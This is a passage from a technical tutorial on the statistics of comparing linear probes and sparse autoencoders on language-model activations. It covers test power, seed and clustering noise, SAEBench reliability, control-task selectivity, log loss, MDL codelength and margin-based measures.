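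Pairing helps less near the ceiling unless the probes make the same mistakes. If the probes at 99.0% and 99.3% made independent errors, both would fail on only about one item in 14,000, and pairing would help very little. It would help a lot if both failed on the same ambiguous or mislabelled items. To detect this gap with 80% probability, a study needs about 15,000 test items if the errors never overlap, but about 2,600 if the 99.0% probe also fails on every item the 99.3% probe gets wrong.

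A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement over the best model of May 2020 that each benchmark in GLUE, a collection of language tests, could detect with 80% power. They used past results to predict how often two strong models would agree, then calculated how large an accuracy gap McNemar's test could detect. On SST-2, a sentiment test with 1,821 test items and a best accuracy of 97.2%, the smallest detectable improvement was 1.02 points. That is more than a third of the remaining errors, while published claims of improvement averaged 0.57 points. On QNLI, with 5,463 items and a best accuracy of 97.5%, the smallest detectable improvement was 0.55 points. Card and colleagues add that significant differences found on small test sets tend to be exaggerated, because only unusually large observed differences reach significance.

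### Noise from seeds, groups and repeated comparisons

Many papers report the spread of a score over several random seeds, but this spread can miss the sampling error completely. Wang separates the two with the law of total variance. Let $A(x, \epsilon)$ be the result on item $x$ with random choices $\epsilon$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

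The first term is data noise, which arises because items vary in difficulty and the test set might have contained different ones. The second is prediction noise, which arises because the result on a fixed item can change from run to run. Rerunning an evaluation on the same items reveals only prediction noise.

Wang found that when language models generate answers, prediction noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of test items, so averaging over repeated answers greatly improves a comparison. The opposite may well be true for linear probes. A convex probe trained to convergence on fixed data gives the same predictions every time, so its prediction noise is close to zero even with few test items. Identical scores across five seeds would then be no evidence that a gap of 0.3 points will hold on new items.

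The formulas above also assume independent items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors when questions are related, such as several about one passage. Probing datasets often have this structure, with many tokens from each sentence or many sentences from each template. If a dataset has 10 tokens from each of 100 sentences, and the probes' results on tokens from the same sentence have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction divides the sample size by $1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.5 = 5.5$. The 1,000 tokens then give about as much precision as 180 independent ones.

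Making many comparisons can also produce false winners. Eight feature sets form 28 pairs, so even if all eight were equally good, we would expect one or two pairs to differ significantly at the 5% level. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies standard corrections to every pairwise comparison, including those a researcher might leave out of the report. Picking the best of many layers creates the same problem.

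### How many examples a probing study needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, offer a procedure for planning a comparison of two probes. The researcher first collects a small pilot dataset and measures the accuracies $R_1$ and $R_2$. A generalisation bound then limits how far a trained probe's accuracy can be from that of the best possible probe of its kind. If this distance is less than half the observed gap for both probes, their order should not change with more data. Setting the bound equal to half the gap and solving for the number of training examples gives

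$$N = \frac{8 \log(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{(R_1 - R_2)^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of possible probes and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Halving the gap quadruples the data requirement.

The guarantee is flawed because Zhu and colleagues undercount the possible probes. For a probe with $D + 1$ weights, each with $2^{32}$ possible values, they set $|\mathcal{F}| = 2^{32} \times (D + 1)$, but the correct count is $2^{32(D+1)}$. In one of their comparisons, using the correct count raises the recommended number of training examples from about 370,000 to more than 100 million. The formula is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb.

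Zhu and colleagues trained probes on datasets of increasing size to find when McNemar's test reached 80% power. On a task of telling past from present tense, the language encoder BERT beat GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, by about 3 points in most runs. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to establish this difference, but 4,096 was enough. When they damaged BERT by training it briefly on scrambled text, its accuracy at detecting swapped words fell by about 13 points, and 256 test sentences were enough to show this larger drop.

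The pilot gap is noisy, and squaring it amplifies the noise. For BERT against GloVe, one pilot showed a gap of only 0.9 points, which raised the recommendation to 4.6 million training examples. In another comparison, 16,384 test items were not enough to separate a logistic regression from a small neural network using the same BERT features. Zhu and colleagues call such a comparison collapsed, meaning that the two options are effectively identical, and they advise against collecting more data for it. That advice is sensible when the pilot gap is tiny, although a test that finds no difference can't prove that two probes are equal. With an error bar, the test can limit how large the difference could be.

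### Sparse probing of rival autoencoders

Comparisons between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend heavily on small differences, because new designs usually change one detail of an older one. A linear probe on all the latents is poorly suited to measuring such changes. An SAE is meant to give each concept its own latent or a small group of them, but the probe can recover a concept even when it is spread over thousands.

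Sparse probing limits the probe to $k$ latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues choose the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes in the training data. For latent $i$, with activation $z_{ji}$ on example $j$, the difference is

$$d_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} z_{ji} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} z_{ji}\right|,$$

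where $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training examples with and without the property. They then train a logistic regression on the selected latents, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

The limit makes the score depend on how a feature set arranges its information. In the running example, the class $c$ and subclass $s$ are each +1 or −1. The feature sets $(c,\; s)$ and $(c + 2s,\; c - 2s)$ are related by an invertible linear map, so a full probe for $c$ scores 100% on both. With $k = 1$, the probe still scores 100% on the first set but at most 75% on the second, because neither variable is enough alone. Sparse probing still does not separate $A$ and $B$, because both store $c$ in their first variable and so score 100% at $k = 1$.

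Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse probes to test whether SAEs help with a practical task. They assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets, including front-page headlines, logical entailment and the sports of named athletes, and probed the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. McNemar's test doesn't apply to AUC, but one can compare two probes by resampling the test items many times and recomputing both AUCs on each resample. The test sets averaged 1,945 items, and the smallest had 100.

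Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They imagined a practitioner who uses validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, and asked whether this practitioner's test score improves when SAE probes are added to the options. They did not simply look for the SAE with the best test score, because the best of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

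With plenty of balanced training data, adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options slightly lowered the average test AUC. The practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. The average can fall because each extra candidate is another chance to choose a probe whose validation score was high by luck. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In a direct comparison, they did worse than logistic regression on both noisy labels and shifted test data.

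A clear difference between probes can mislead for reasons unrelated to sampling error. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over the whole text. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that this pooling raised the SAE probes' share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%, while the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins came from a weak baseline, a problem that more test items would not have fixed.

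The slight upward trend from older to newer SAE designs was not statistically significant, though the measurement may be too coarse to confirm a real trend.

### Reseeding a fixed autoencoder

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the measurement itself. The audit covers six evaluations from SAEBench. Default sparse probing uses five datasets, while a newer variant, sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and chooses the probe's penalty by cross-validation. Two others remove latents and measure the effect on probes:

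- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for related classes.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two attributes coincide, such as profession and gender, then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

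The remaining two do not rely on probe accuracy. Autointerp tests whether a written description of a latent predicts when the latent is active, and RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others.

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on one fixed SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. Since the SAE stayed the same, all the variation was noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the difference between two single-run scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, Chanin used the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a threshold of

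$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

for 95% confidence.

| Evaluation | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, leaving other facts unchanged | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Default sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
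| Default sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Single runs thus cannot distinguish two SAEs that differ by 0.02 on default sparse probing at $k = 1$, while the same gap on sae-probes would be well outside the noise. Much of the lower noise on sae-probes probably comes from its larger number of datasets, since independent errors partly cancel in an average. Running each SAE with several seeds also lowers the threshold, the smallest difference that can be resolved. For $S$ runs per SAE, Chanin's formula for the threshold is $t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$, or about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. The paper prints $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which do not follow from the formula. For default sparse probing at $k = 1$, five runs lower the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.013.

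These thresholds come from one SAE, and the noise can be quite different for another. Across the four SAEs that Chanin reseeded, the standard deviation ranged from 0.003 to 0.009 for default sparse probing at $k = 1$, and from 0.003 to 0.025 for TPP with 50 latents removed. More importantly, reseeding an evaluation of one SAE doesn't show how much the score would change if someone trained another SAE with the same design.

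### Telling similar autoencoders apart

To measure that variation, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, which has nested dictionaries trained so that the first latents also work without the rest. The variants differed only in how many nested sizes they used at each training step. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds, scored it at nine points in training, and split the variance of every score into parts due to the variant, the training seed and changes during training.

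In simulations of pure noise, the variant explained more than 20% of the variance less than once in a thousand trials. On the real SAEs, it exceeded 20% for only seven of 34 metrics. Four of these measure reconstruction or the share of latents in use, and the other three are sae-probes at $k = 1$, sae-probes at $k = 5$ and one RAVEL score. For default sparse probing at $k = 1$, the variant explained 5% of the variance and the training seed explained 71%. If a researcher trained each variant once and ranked them by this score, the ranking would mostly reflect differences between seeds.

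The evaluations also ranked the SAEs differently. Chanin compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between informative metrics was 0.44 for four deliberately different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar variants. The rankings from default sparse probing at $k = 1$ and at $k = 10$ even had a correlation of −0.4, although a single correlation over four items is weak evidence. Metrics with low noise could also differ, as the reconstruction metrics favoured the variant with one nested size for all three seeds, while sae-probes at $k = 5$ favoured the one with two.

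Reconstruction error separated the SAEs best, which might suggest using it to break ties. But reconstruction scores can saturate as well. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. Almost all of that variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component, and the SAEs left 33% of the variance outside it unexplained. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the rest is larger than the reported one by a factor of

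$$\frac{1}{1 - w_1},$$

or about 890 for Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, the share was 78% and the factor only about 4.6, so the problem is much milder in the model that Chanin used.

### Checks against known features

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin used artificial activations, each a sparse sum of directions from a known list of 16,384. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and scored how closely each SAE's learned directions matched the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

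Sparse probing did reasonably well. When the target was a single feature that the SAEs had room to learn, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the true match was 0.70 at $k = 1$ and 0.76 at $k = 4$. It fell to 0.49 at $k = 16$, probably because accuracy saturated. Almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at that $k$, while the true match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When targets combined two or three features with "and" and "or", the correlation at $k = 16$ was 0.87.

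TPP and SCR did not reliably track how well SAEs matched the true features. With the standard setting of 10 removed latents, TPP's correlation with the true match was −0.03. SCR's was 0.65, but a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. On real language-model SAEs, both scores fell during training with 500 latents removed, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. Chanin advises against using either score.

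In a further test, Chanin deliberately broke a Gemma-2-2B SAE by shuffling its decoder, so that each latent wrote back the wrong direction. SCR and TPP fell to nearly zero, but default sparse probing only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and sae-probes stayed at 0.881. Sparse probing uses only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder has little effect on its score. Chanin also replaced the SAE with a random one that had equally many active latents, and it still scored about 0.745 on both probing tests. The useful range of these scores therefore starts near 0.745 rather than 0.5, which makes a small gap a larger share of that range.

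### A tie used as a check

Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replaced the fixed activation function of an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a trainable ratio of two polynomials and fine-tuned the result. They wanted better reconstruction with the same number of active latents, and used probes only to check that the change had not damaged the features. On eight SAEBench datasets for the language model Pythia-160M, probes averaged 93.71% accuracy on the new SAE and 93.69% on the original. Yin and colleagues note that every difference was within 0.3 points and comparable to the probe's seed noise. They call the comparison a sanity check and do not claim that the new SAE is more interpretable.

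The eight differences range from −0.14 to +0.28 points, and a standard 95% interval for their average runs from about −0.08 to +0.12. If the eight datasets are representative, an average loss of more than a tenth of a point is therefore unlikely. The interval is based on only one fine-tuned SAE, so it doesn't account for variation between fine-tuning runs.

The same two SAEs differed clearly in reconstruction. The new SAE's squared error was 35% lower (1.38 against 2.12 in the paper's units), with about 160 active latents in each. But the probes used all 16,384 latents, so they could have recombined concepts that the fine-tuning had scattered over many of them. The tied probing scores are good evidence that the information remained linearly readable, but much weaker evidence that individual latents kept their meaning.

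## Measuring how easily the label is learned

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even though one needs a hundred labelled examples and the other thousands, or one works with a few rough weights and the other depends on the exact values of many. A score that includes these requirements can sometimes distinguish feature sets that give equal accuracy on a coarse target.

The idea came from language research, where probes for part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) did almost as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones, much as the theory of random features would suggest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, recount that Zhang and Bowman solved this in 2018 by giving the probes less training data, after which the trained networks did clearly better than the random ones.

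### Learning curves with little data

A learning curve plots a probe's held-out score against the number of training examples. When accuracy saturates, probes on different representations score about the same with many training examples, but their scores may still differ with few. To draw the curve for each representation, a researcher trains the same kind of probe on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and scores each probe on the same test set. Small training sets give noisy scores, so each point should be an average over several random draws of training examples.

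Hewitt and Liang trained probes on about 40,000, 4,000 and 400 sentences. For part of speech, reducing the data lowered accuracy much less on real labels than on random ones. But when the probe had to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree, accuracy on the real task also fell a good deal. The right amount of data therefore depends on the task, and a researcher who reports results for only one training set size can influence the result by choosing that size.

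### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's score came from memorisation. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, using roughly the frequencies of the real tags. The word kept that tag in every sentence, so "run" might be labelled an adjective wherever it appeared.

A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It has to guess on words missing from the training set, which limits its score. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

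They applied linear probes to ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers on top of context-free word vectors. As a baseline, they passed the same word vectors through an untrained network.

| Representation | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

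The probe on layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than the probe on layer 2 but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses word identity to predict the part of speech. In the companion post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, they add that the result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

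The choice of probe affects selectivity even more than the choice of layer. On layer 1, a neural network probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags, about the same as the linear probe. But it also scored 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

Selectivity is better suited to choosing a probe than to breaking a tie between feature sets. It is real accuracy minus control accuracy, so if two feature sets have the same real accuracy, the one with lower control accuracy has higher selectivity. Word identity is harder to decode from that feature set, which may be a reason to trust its probe more but isn't evidence that it represents part of speech better.

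Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, dispute the method's assumption that a representation can't contain random labels and that control accuracy therefore depends only on the probe. If this were true, control accuracy should stay the same when the representation changes. They tested this by replacing the weights of the language model GPT-2 with random ones. Control accuracy fell from 48.75% to 35.76% for a logistic regression and from 69.58% to 45.71% for a small neural network. The labels are random, but each word always gets the same one, so a trained model may make them easier to learn by making word identity easy to read.

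This objection matters when choosing a probing method. Li and colleagues also tested a method that trains a prefix to the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. When GPT-2's weights were random, this method barely beat guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn little of the task on its own. Yet on the trained model its selectivity was 19.8, compared with 40.8 for logistic regression, which would make it the worse method by that measure.

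Later work shows other ways the control can dominate the result. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity during the training of two Pythia language models. For two measures of grammatical structure, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint because word identity was easier to read than the true labels. It still rose steadily during training, so only its trend was informative.

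Selectivity can also saturate. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports results for parity probes on small sequence models, with a control that shuffled the labels across sequences. The real probes scored between 99.97% and 100%, and the control probes stayed within 0.2 points of 50% in every layer. The difference between them was therefore always about 50 points, so selectivity could not distinguish the representations.

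### Log loss

Accuracy counts a prediction as correct whether the probe gives the right class a probability of 51% or 99%. Log loss takes this probability into account by averaging $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives the correct label. It is the same cross-entropy that probes minimise in training, but measured in bits and on held-out data. A probability of 99% gives a loss of about 0.01 bits, and 51% gives about 0.97 bits.

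The earlier example $A = (3c,\; s)$ and its rescaled version $(0.1c,\; s)$ illustrate the difference. Suppose a logistic probe reads $c$ from the first coordinate with a weight of 1. It scores 100% on both, but gives the correct class a probability of 95% on $A$ and 52% on the rescaled version. Its log loss is therefore 0.07 bits on $A$ and 0.93 bits on the rescaled version.

This difference exists only because we fixed the weight. A probe without a penalty could make up for the smaller signal with a weight 30 times larger. If the classes are perfectly separable, it can bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing the weights. Comparisons by log loss therefore need the same penalty and the same feature scaling for both representations.

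A probe can also have good accuracy but poor log loss. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), linear probes predicted the answers to four-option visual questions from the activations of five versions of a vision-language model. At one position in the sequence, selectivity exceeded 25 points for all five versions. But for three of them, the probe's held-out log loss was worse than that of a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer. This can happen when a probe is often right but very confident when it is wrong, because assigning the correct answer a probability of 0.1% gives a loss of about 10 bits.

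### Codelength

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures in bits how hard the label is to learn from the representation. In its setup, a sender has the representation $x_i$ and the label $y_i$ of each of $n$ inputs, and a receiver has only the representations. The codelength is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

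With $K$ equally likely classes and no probe, each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits, for a total of $n\log_2 K$. This is the uniform code. If both sides have the same trained probe, the sender can use short codes for labels to which it gives a high probability. The best code for an event of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the labels cost

$$L_{\text{data}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

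where $\theta$ stands for the probe's weights. This is simply the log loss summed over the dataset. But the receiver doesn't have the probe yet, and a probe that had memorised every label would make the sum almost zero. A fair count has to include the cost of the probe, and Voita and Titov include it in two ways.

The variational code sends the weights explicitly. If the sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution $\alpha(\theta)$ and on a precision $\epsilon$ for each of the $m$ weights, a particular setting of the weights has a probability of about $\alpha(\theta)\epsilon^m$, so sending it takes $-\log_2\alpha(\theta) - m\log_2\epsilon$ bits.

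This is wasteful, because many weights could change a little without affecting the predictions. The sender can instead draw the weights at random from a distribution $\beta(\theta)$, which is narrow for weights that need exact values and wide for the rest. The random choice can itself carry $-\log_2\beta(\theta) - m\log_2\epsilon$ bits of some other message, which the receiver gets back and which therefore don't count as a cost. When we subtract them, the precision cancels and leaves $\log_2(\beta(\theta)/\alpha(\theta))$. The average of this quantity over $\beta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $\beta$ has moved from the prior. The labels then cost $L_{\text{data}}(\theta)$ bits with whichever weights $\theta$ the sender drew, so the total is on average

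$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[L_{\text{data}}(\theta)\big].$$

Training minimises this total over $\beta$. For example, encoding a weight with a standard normal prior takes 5.5 bits if the weight must be 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 3.3 bits if a standard deviation of 0.5 is good enough. If the weight doesn't matter, $\beta$ can equal the prior and encoding it takes zero bits.

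The online code never sends the weights. The two sides agree on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seed, and divide the data into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The sender transmits the first block with the uniform code. Both sides then train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have been sent:

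$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ are the weights after training on the first $t_j$ labels. Each probe encodes only labels it hasn't seen, so memorisation doesn't help. The online code works with an ordinary linear probe, whereas the variational code needs a Bayesian one.

In the following example, we send 1,000 yes-or-no labels using two feature sets, $P$ and $Q$. Both reach a log loss of 0.02 bits per label, but $Q$ takes longer.

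| Labels | Bits per label, $P$ | Bits per label, $Q$ | Total bits, $P$ | Total bits, $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| 201–400 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4 | 40 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 12 | 12 |
| All | | | 118 | 202 |

Sending 1,000 labels at the final loss would take 20 bits. The other 98 bits for $P$ and 182 for $Q$ come from learning the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes these extra bits as the area between the learning curve and its final level. The result therefore depends on the learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes. A badly tuned optimiser lengthens the code even if the representation is fine, so the optimiser needs to be tuned equally carefully for both feature sets.

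### Codelengths for ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using a neural-network probe with two hidden layers. Each cell shows the result for the real tags, followed by the result for the random ones.

| Representation | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
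| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Voita and Titov also report compression, which is the uniform codelength divided by the actual one. The training set had 950,028 labels in 45 classes, so the uniform code takes

$$950{,}028 \times \log_2 45 \approx 950{,}028 \times 5.492 \approx 5.22 \text{ million bits}.$$

The uniform codelength is 5,095 kbits if a kilobit is 1,024 bits, the convention that reproduces the published figures. Dividing it by the layer 1 codelength of 85 kbits gives a compression of about 60, and dividing it by the layer 2 codelength of 103 kbits gives about 49. The published values, computed from unrounded codelengths, are 59.76 and 49.67. The code takes 0.09 bits per label with layer 1 and 0.11 with layer 2, compared with 5.49 for the uniform code.

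Layers 1 and 2 are 0.2 points apart in accuracy, but layer 2 needs 21% more bits. The order by accuracy wasn't even stable. With one random seed, layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31%, and with another, layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38%. The codelengths stayed well apart for all five seeds. (A convex linear probe would not have this seed noise, so the advantage in stability is probably smaller there.)

On both layers, encoding the random tags takes more than five times as many bits as encoding the real ones. Much of the increase comes from the bits needed to describe the probe. The variational method removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 neurons in the last two stages of the probe for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but the codelength was still much shorter for the real ones.

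ELMo's layer 1 is better by codelength, because the real tags are easier to learn there, but layer 2 is better by selectivity, because the random tags are harder to learn there. The codelengths for the random tags also show this difference, at 612 kbits for layer 2 and 470 for layer 1. If word identity helps a probe to predict part of speech, both results could arise because word identity is easier to access in layer 1. A researcher should therefore decide in advance whether easy access to word identity counts for or against a layer.

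Voita and Titov conclude that the variational and online codes agree, and for large differences they do. Smaller differences are less reliable. In an experiment on naming an entity's type, layer 1 had the shorter variational code (27 kbits against 30), but layer 2 had the shorter online code (26 against 27). On a two-class task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, layer 2's variational code was longer with the trained network than with an untrained one (56.8 against 54.3 kbits), but its online code was shorter (55 against 65). Voita and Titov also mention that Blier and Ollivier (2018) found variational codes to be far worse than online ones on images. If the two codes rank a pair of feature sets differently, codelength doesn't establish which set makes the label easier to learn.

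### Dependence on dataset size

The amount of data also affects a comparison by codelength. In the example with $P$ and $Q$, the code for $Q$ was 71% longer with 1,000 labels. With 100,000 labels, the totals would be 2,098 bits for $P$ and 2,182 for $Q$, a difference of only 4%. The code for $Q$ is still 84 bits longer, but sending the labels at the final loss now takes far more bits than that.

*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses compression to compare datasets of different sizes. Dividing by the uniform codelength puts them on one scale, but compression still depends on the number of labels. For $P$, it rises from 8.5 at 1,000 labels to 47.7 at 100,000, although the representation stays the same.

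If the final losses differ, more data can change which code is shorter. For example, if one code takes $100 + 0.10n$ bits for $n$ labels and another takes $280 + 0.01n$, the first is shorter below 2,000 labels and the second above.

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) therefore propose fixing a target loss $\varepsilon$ instead of a dataset size. Their $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the number of examples a probe needs to reach the target. Surplus description length counts only the bits above the target. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $P$ needs 100 examples and has a surplus of 98 bits, while $Q$ needs 400 examples and has a surplus of 182 bits. Adding more labels does not change these numbers. However, someone has to choose $\varepsilon$, and the measures cannot compare two feature sets if neither reaches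 the target.

### Recent uses of codelength

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied the online code to a coarse label, the gender of the person in a biography. They probed language encoders using a dataset of 396,347 biographies to test whether methods for reducing gender bias remove this information from the activations. They define compression as the online codelength divided by the uniform codelength, but their values are far above 1 and only make sense if the ratio is inverted.

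In the final layer of the original BERT-large, compression was 23.08. Training the model from scratch on text with altered gender terms reduced it to 11.98, but applying the same treatment after pretraining reduced it only to 20.34. In the smaller BERT-base, extra dropout after pretraining raised compression from 23.47 to 24.63. So some methods that improved scores on bias benchmarks left gender about as easy to read as before.

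Even the strongest treatment left most of the information accessible. A uniform code for two classes takes 1 bit per label, so a compression of 11.98 means 0.083 bits per label. Every wrong prediction adds at least 1 bit, because the correct class then has a probability of at most one half. The probes must therefore have been right on at least 91.7% of the labels, compared with at least 95.7% for the original model. The codelengths differed by a factor of almost two, though the gap in accuracy may have been modest.

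Codelength can also saturate. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) fed pure sine waves to Chronos-Bolt, a time series forecasting model, and trained probes to tell higher frequencies from lower ones in seven two-class tasks. They report space saving, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual to uniform codelength. Space saving was close to 1 and accuracy was nearly perfect in all four decoder blocks. Only the output layer differed noticeably, with a mean accuracy of 95.67%. With random labels, the probes saved no space anywhere, so the control didn't separate the blocks either.

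Some of this flatness could come from the choice of scale. Space savings of 0.98 and 0.99 look nearly equal on a chart, but the first code is twice as long as the second. On the same scale, BERT-large would score 0.957 before its strongest treatment and 0.917 after it. When space savings are close to 1, a comparison should report code lengths in bits.

### Margins and DirectProbe

A margin measures the room that a representation leaves for the boundary. For a boundary $w \cdot x + b = 0$ and labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, it is the distance from the boundary to the closest input,

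$$\min_i \frac{y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b)}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

and a support vector machine finds the boundary that makes this distance as large as possible. In $A$ the margin for $c$ is 3, and in the rescaled version $(0.1c,\; s)$ it is 0.1. Multiplying all activations by 10 also multiplies the margin by 10, so it only makes sense to compare margins after bringing the representations to a common scale. The margin also depends on the few inputs nearest the boundary, and one mislabelled example can ruin it.

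*DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) extends this idea to many classes and to representations that no linear boundary can separate. The method starts with every training example as its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the smallest convex region around the merged cluster would overlap a cluster with another label. When no more merges are possible, the number of clusters and the distances between them describe the layout of the labels.

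If the method ends with one cluster per label, a linear boundary can separate any two labels. On a part-of-speech task with 17 labels, four of five language encoders gave 17 clusters. The fifth, RoBERTa-large, gave 1,487, even though a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of its training data. A few awkward examples can therefore raise the count sharply. The count is also of little use when there are more dimensions than examples, because almost any labelling is then separable.

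The distance between two clusters is twice the margin of the best linear boundary between them. Zhou and Srikumar found that classifiers confuse labels more often when the distance between their clusters is small. When they classified the relation between two nouns, the 20 pairs of labels with the smallest distances, out of 45, accounted for 93% of the errors. Fine-tuning the encoder BERT on this task raised the smallest distance between labels from 0.42 to 4.73, while the best accuracy rose only from 86.9% to 90.0%. Distance was far more sensitive than accuracy in this case, although some of its increase could reflect larger activations overall.

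For a two-class target with separable classes, DirectProbe ends with two clusters and one distance, so it adds nothing to the margin.

### Two feature sets with the same class signal

Zhou and Srikumar observe that, by this standard, the ideal representation for a task is the label itself. A feature set containing only $3c$ would be at least as easy to learn from as $A$, because it has the same margin and the probe has one fewer weight to learn. A short codelength can therefore mean that a representation has discarded everything except the label, which would be a serious loss for a general-purpose encoder.

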